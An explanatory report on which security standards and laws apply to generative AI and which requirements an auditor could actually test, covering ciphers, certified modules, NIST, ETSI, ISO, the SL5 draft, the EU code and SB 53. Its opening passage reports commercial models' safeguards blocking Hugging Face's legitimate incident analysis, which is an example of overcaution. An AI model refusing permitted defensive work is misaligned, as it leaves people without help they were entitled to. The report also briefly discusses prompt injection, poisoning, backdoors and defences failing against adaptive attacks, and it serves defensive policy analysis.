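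The signatories also argue that AI can help defenders repair flaws that have built up over years, an opportunity they call "the defenders' window", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. The window may be short, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April that open-source and Chinese developers would match Mythos's hacking abilities within six to 12 months.

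One of the letter's requests is that AI companies give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents. Hugging Face needed such access in July, when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models and their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

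## Which security standards apply to generative AI, and what do they leave out?

The security standards for ordinary computer systems also apply to generative AI, and since 2025 governments and standards bodies have added documents specifically for AI. The general standards are precise about ciphers and the devices that hold keys. The AI documents cover poisoning, copying and prompt injection, but they rarely set measurable limits that an auditor could check.

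### What the general standards require

FIPS 197, the US federal standard for AES, defines the algorithm exactly. Encrypting the block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff under the 128-bit key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f must produce 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a. A laboratory can run many such examples through a product, which fails if even one bit is wrong. Passing shows that the product computes AES correctly, but not that its owner keeps the key secret.

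FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, which are the software libraries, chips or boxes that encrypt data and hold keys. Accredited laboratories test them, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificates. The standard has four security levels. A software library can reach level one, while a level-three device must erase its secret keys if someone opens the case.

Each certificate covers particular versions of one module, so an AI company could use a certified module for its disks and still write customers' prompts to an unencrypted log. New mathematics can also weaken the algorithms in a module after it is certified. Many certified modules use P-256, one of the elliptic curves now in doubt, to agree on keys.

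ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there, chooses controls and regularly checks that they work. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including rules for using cryptography, but prescribes no cipher or key length. An outside auditor certifies the company's security programme, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate shows that the programme is organised, but only within the scope the company chose. That scope might include the public chatbot but leave out the research machines that hold the model's weights, so customers should read the scope statement too.

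NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, control SC-13 requires an organisation to list its uses of cryptography and choose a type for each. A chatbot operator could enter AES-256 for stored conversations and overlook the embeddings made from them. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the catalogue, but FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has traditionally checked services against a selection of its controls. FedRAMP approval is good evidence about access rules, logs and encryption, but it doesn't show how often a model follows instructions hidden in an email.

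### NIST's unfinished work on AI

NIST is adapting its general documents to AI in two projects, and neither had produced a final version by autumn 2026. One of these, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft in December 2025, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, the agency held three working sessions in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments.

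The other project is a set of overlays, each of which selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Operators of chatbots and agents therefore still have no draft overlay. Both projects now have "Super Intelligence" in their names because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

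NIST finished AI 100-2, its report on attacks against machine learning, in March 2025. The report classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and discusses the limits of known defences. It gives engineers a shared vocabulary for poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection, but contains no requirements for companies to comply with.

The NSA, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It recommends encrypting data with AES-256, storing it on devices that meet FIPS 140-3, and using quantum-resistant signatures to authenticate changes to datasets. It also covers poisoned data and recommends tracking where data came from. The guidance is voluntary, and much of it would apply to any valuable database.

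### The European baseline and the ISO guide

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, goes further than guidance because many of its provisions are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow it. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as their own.

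An auditor could easily check some of the ETSI standard's provisions, such as the requirements that developers keep an inventory of their assets and publish hashes of the model components they give to others. Other provisions are impossible to verify fully. For example, developers and operators must ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but every defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against adaptive attackers. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply.

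No provision in the standard mentions encryption. If weights or training data could be confidential, the developer must put "proportionate protections" in place, which leaves the choice of cipher, key length and key storage to the developer. The standard calls only for published hashes, which protect less than signatures do. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks, but no provision mentions it. The most relevant provision requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

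ISO/IEC (2026) published standard 27090 on 14 October 2026. It explains how to detect and reduce attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by a security consultancy, counts at least a dozen threats with about a page of advice on each, and criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. That gap is serious because people with permission to hold the weights leaked both LLaMA and the Mistral model. The standard offers only guidance, so an auditor cannot certify that an organisation meets it.

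### A draft for the highest security level

The strictest document is a draft for RAND's level five, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for a non-profit task force. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the first version concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

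The draft puts the most important models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site and run only approved, signed code. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave, and any larger amount has to travel on encrypted disks. Having to do so might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

The wider network around the enclaves may link several sites. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher, so a fault in one supplier's product would not expose the traffic. But if both devices used the same public-key method to agree on keys, one mathematical breakthrough could defeat both.

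The draft also requires AI chips to decrypt data internally and keep it hidden from the computer that controls them. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the main processor to isolate its memory. Developers can't fix this by tightening their procedures, so they would have to influence chip designs years in advance.

The required screening of outside data for poisoning and hidden instructions is less certain to work. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Their draft also prohibits outside network connections, so it suits a laboratory that uses its models for internal research but could not apply to a public chatbot.

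### What European and Californian law requires

Legal duties depend on what a model is used for and how powerful it is. The law firm Cooley lists the current European dates for these duties, which reflect an amendment published in July 2026.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of those models in the EU | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
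| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring or education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of AI safety components in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The text, as reproduced by DATUREX, lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but doesn't specify how well a system must resist any of them. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but a system that uses a language model to rank job applicants could be. Cooley explains that the EU postponed these duties mainly because the technical standards spelling out what they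 require were not ready.

The EU's requirements for general-purpose models already apply. They include adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's security chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

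The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced in English by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to ensure that unreleased model weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", with "at least 256-bit security" and with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys inside a computer. Developers may decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. They must also use confidential computing "as appropriate".

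AES-256 provides 256-bit security for a stored file. The requirement is harder to meet in transit, where an attacker can target the key exchange instead of the cipher. Even before the discoveries of 2026, Curve25519 offered only about 128 bits. Cryptographers designed ML-KEM-768, the version in the most common hybrid key exchange, to be about as hard to break as AES-192, and the larger ML-KEM-1024 to match AES-256. If the drafters meant the strength of the whole connection, not just the AES key length, many ordinary TLS connections would fall short.

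Large developers may prefer a key management system to a Trusted Platform Module. The code allows this if the alternative achieves the same objective and the developer justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As downloadable models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models, even if their owners still consider the weights valuable.

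The code's security measures mostly protect model weights. They include output limits, checks for tampered training data and tests by outsiders, but no specific protection for customers' prompts or stored conversations. Data-protection law covers those prompts and conversations when they contain personal information. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists encryption among the appropriate safeguards, again without naming a cipher.

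California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The law doesn't prescribe encryption or a security level, so a developer could comply with a modest plan as long as it described the plan honestly and carried it out. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

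The two sets of rules also treat the theft of model weights differently. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California's duty to report such incidents would therefore not apply if a thief copied a model and did nothing visible with it.

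### What an auditor could test

The table uses "testable" for a requirement that two competent auditors could check and reach the same answer.

| Threat | Ordinary control | AI-specific document | Is there a testable requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen file | AES and managed keys | EU code, for weights | Yes, 256-bit encryption and protected keys |
| Intercepted traffic | TLS or network encryption devices | EU code, for weights; draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for links between sites | Yes, including certified devices in the draft |
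| Access by the machine's operator | Access control and logs | EU code and the same draft | Partly. An auditor can check attestation, but not rule out physical attacks |
| Traffic patterns | Padding and grouping of messages | No specific requirement in the EU code or from ETSI | No |
| Memorisation | Removing sensitive data before training | ETSI recommends checking whether outputs reveal training data | No agreed test or limit |
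| Extraction and distillation | Rate limits and account checks | ETSI and EU code | Partly. An auditor can confirm that limits exist, but neither document gives a figure |
| Poisoning | Hashes, signatures and records of sources | ETSI, EU code and Article 15 | Partly. Records are checkable, but the absence of a backdoor is not |
| Prompt injection | Least privilege, isolation and human approval | ISO/IEC 27090, and ETSI on permissions | Partly. Permissions are checkable, but no document sets a maximum success rate |

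Traffic patterns are the oddest omission from the standards, because padding is a well-understood defence and the leakage that remains can be measured. A standard could require providers to test their services with a published classifier and report the score, but there is no equally dependable test for backdoors.

### Does AI need standards of its own?

Some security specialists regard AI security as ordinary security applied to a new kind of software. IsecT points out that AI systems run on conventional computers and networks, so they face the usual risks as well as those specific to AI. ISO acknowledges in its summary of standard 27090 that "established cybersecurity practices remain essential". Past breaches support this view. Ordinary security practice already tells companies to protect their databases with passwords, and time spent on paperwork for a new AI standard could delay more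 urgent fixes.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which led to the ETSI standard, argues that AI needs its own rules because it differs from other software, citing poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about backdoors and secret loyalties in models, recommends that NIST write voluntary standards specifically for leading AI developers. These would cover both development and deployment and would eventually address attacks by the most capable states. A general standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company consider these threats, but a company unfamiliar with poisoning could easily leave it out of its risk assessment.

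Most of the new work builds on existing standards. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing security controls according to the risks that AI adds to a system. NIST's overlays follow the same principle. Thiergart and colleagues also wrote their draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, partly because high-security organisations already use that catalogue and would only have to learn the differences.

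Security standards work well for files, keys and networks because engineers know what to require. They help less with memorisation and prompt injection, where engineers can't yet guarantee protection. Suppose a standard allowed hidden instructions to succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need 299 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, because 0.99^299 is just under 5 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

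A standard could more usefully regulate what an AI assistant can do. For example, it could require a person's approval before an assistant that reads emails from strangers sends files to a new address. An auditor can check that rule without predicting future attacks.
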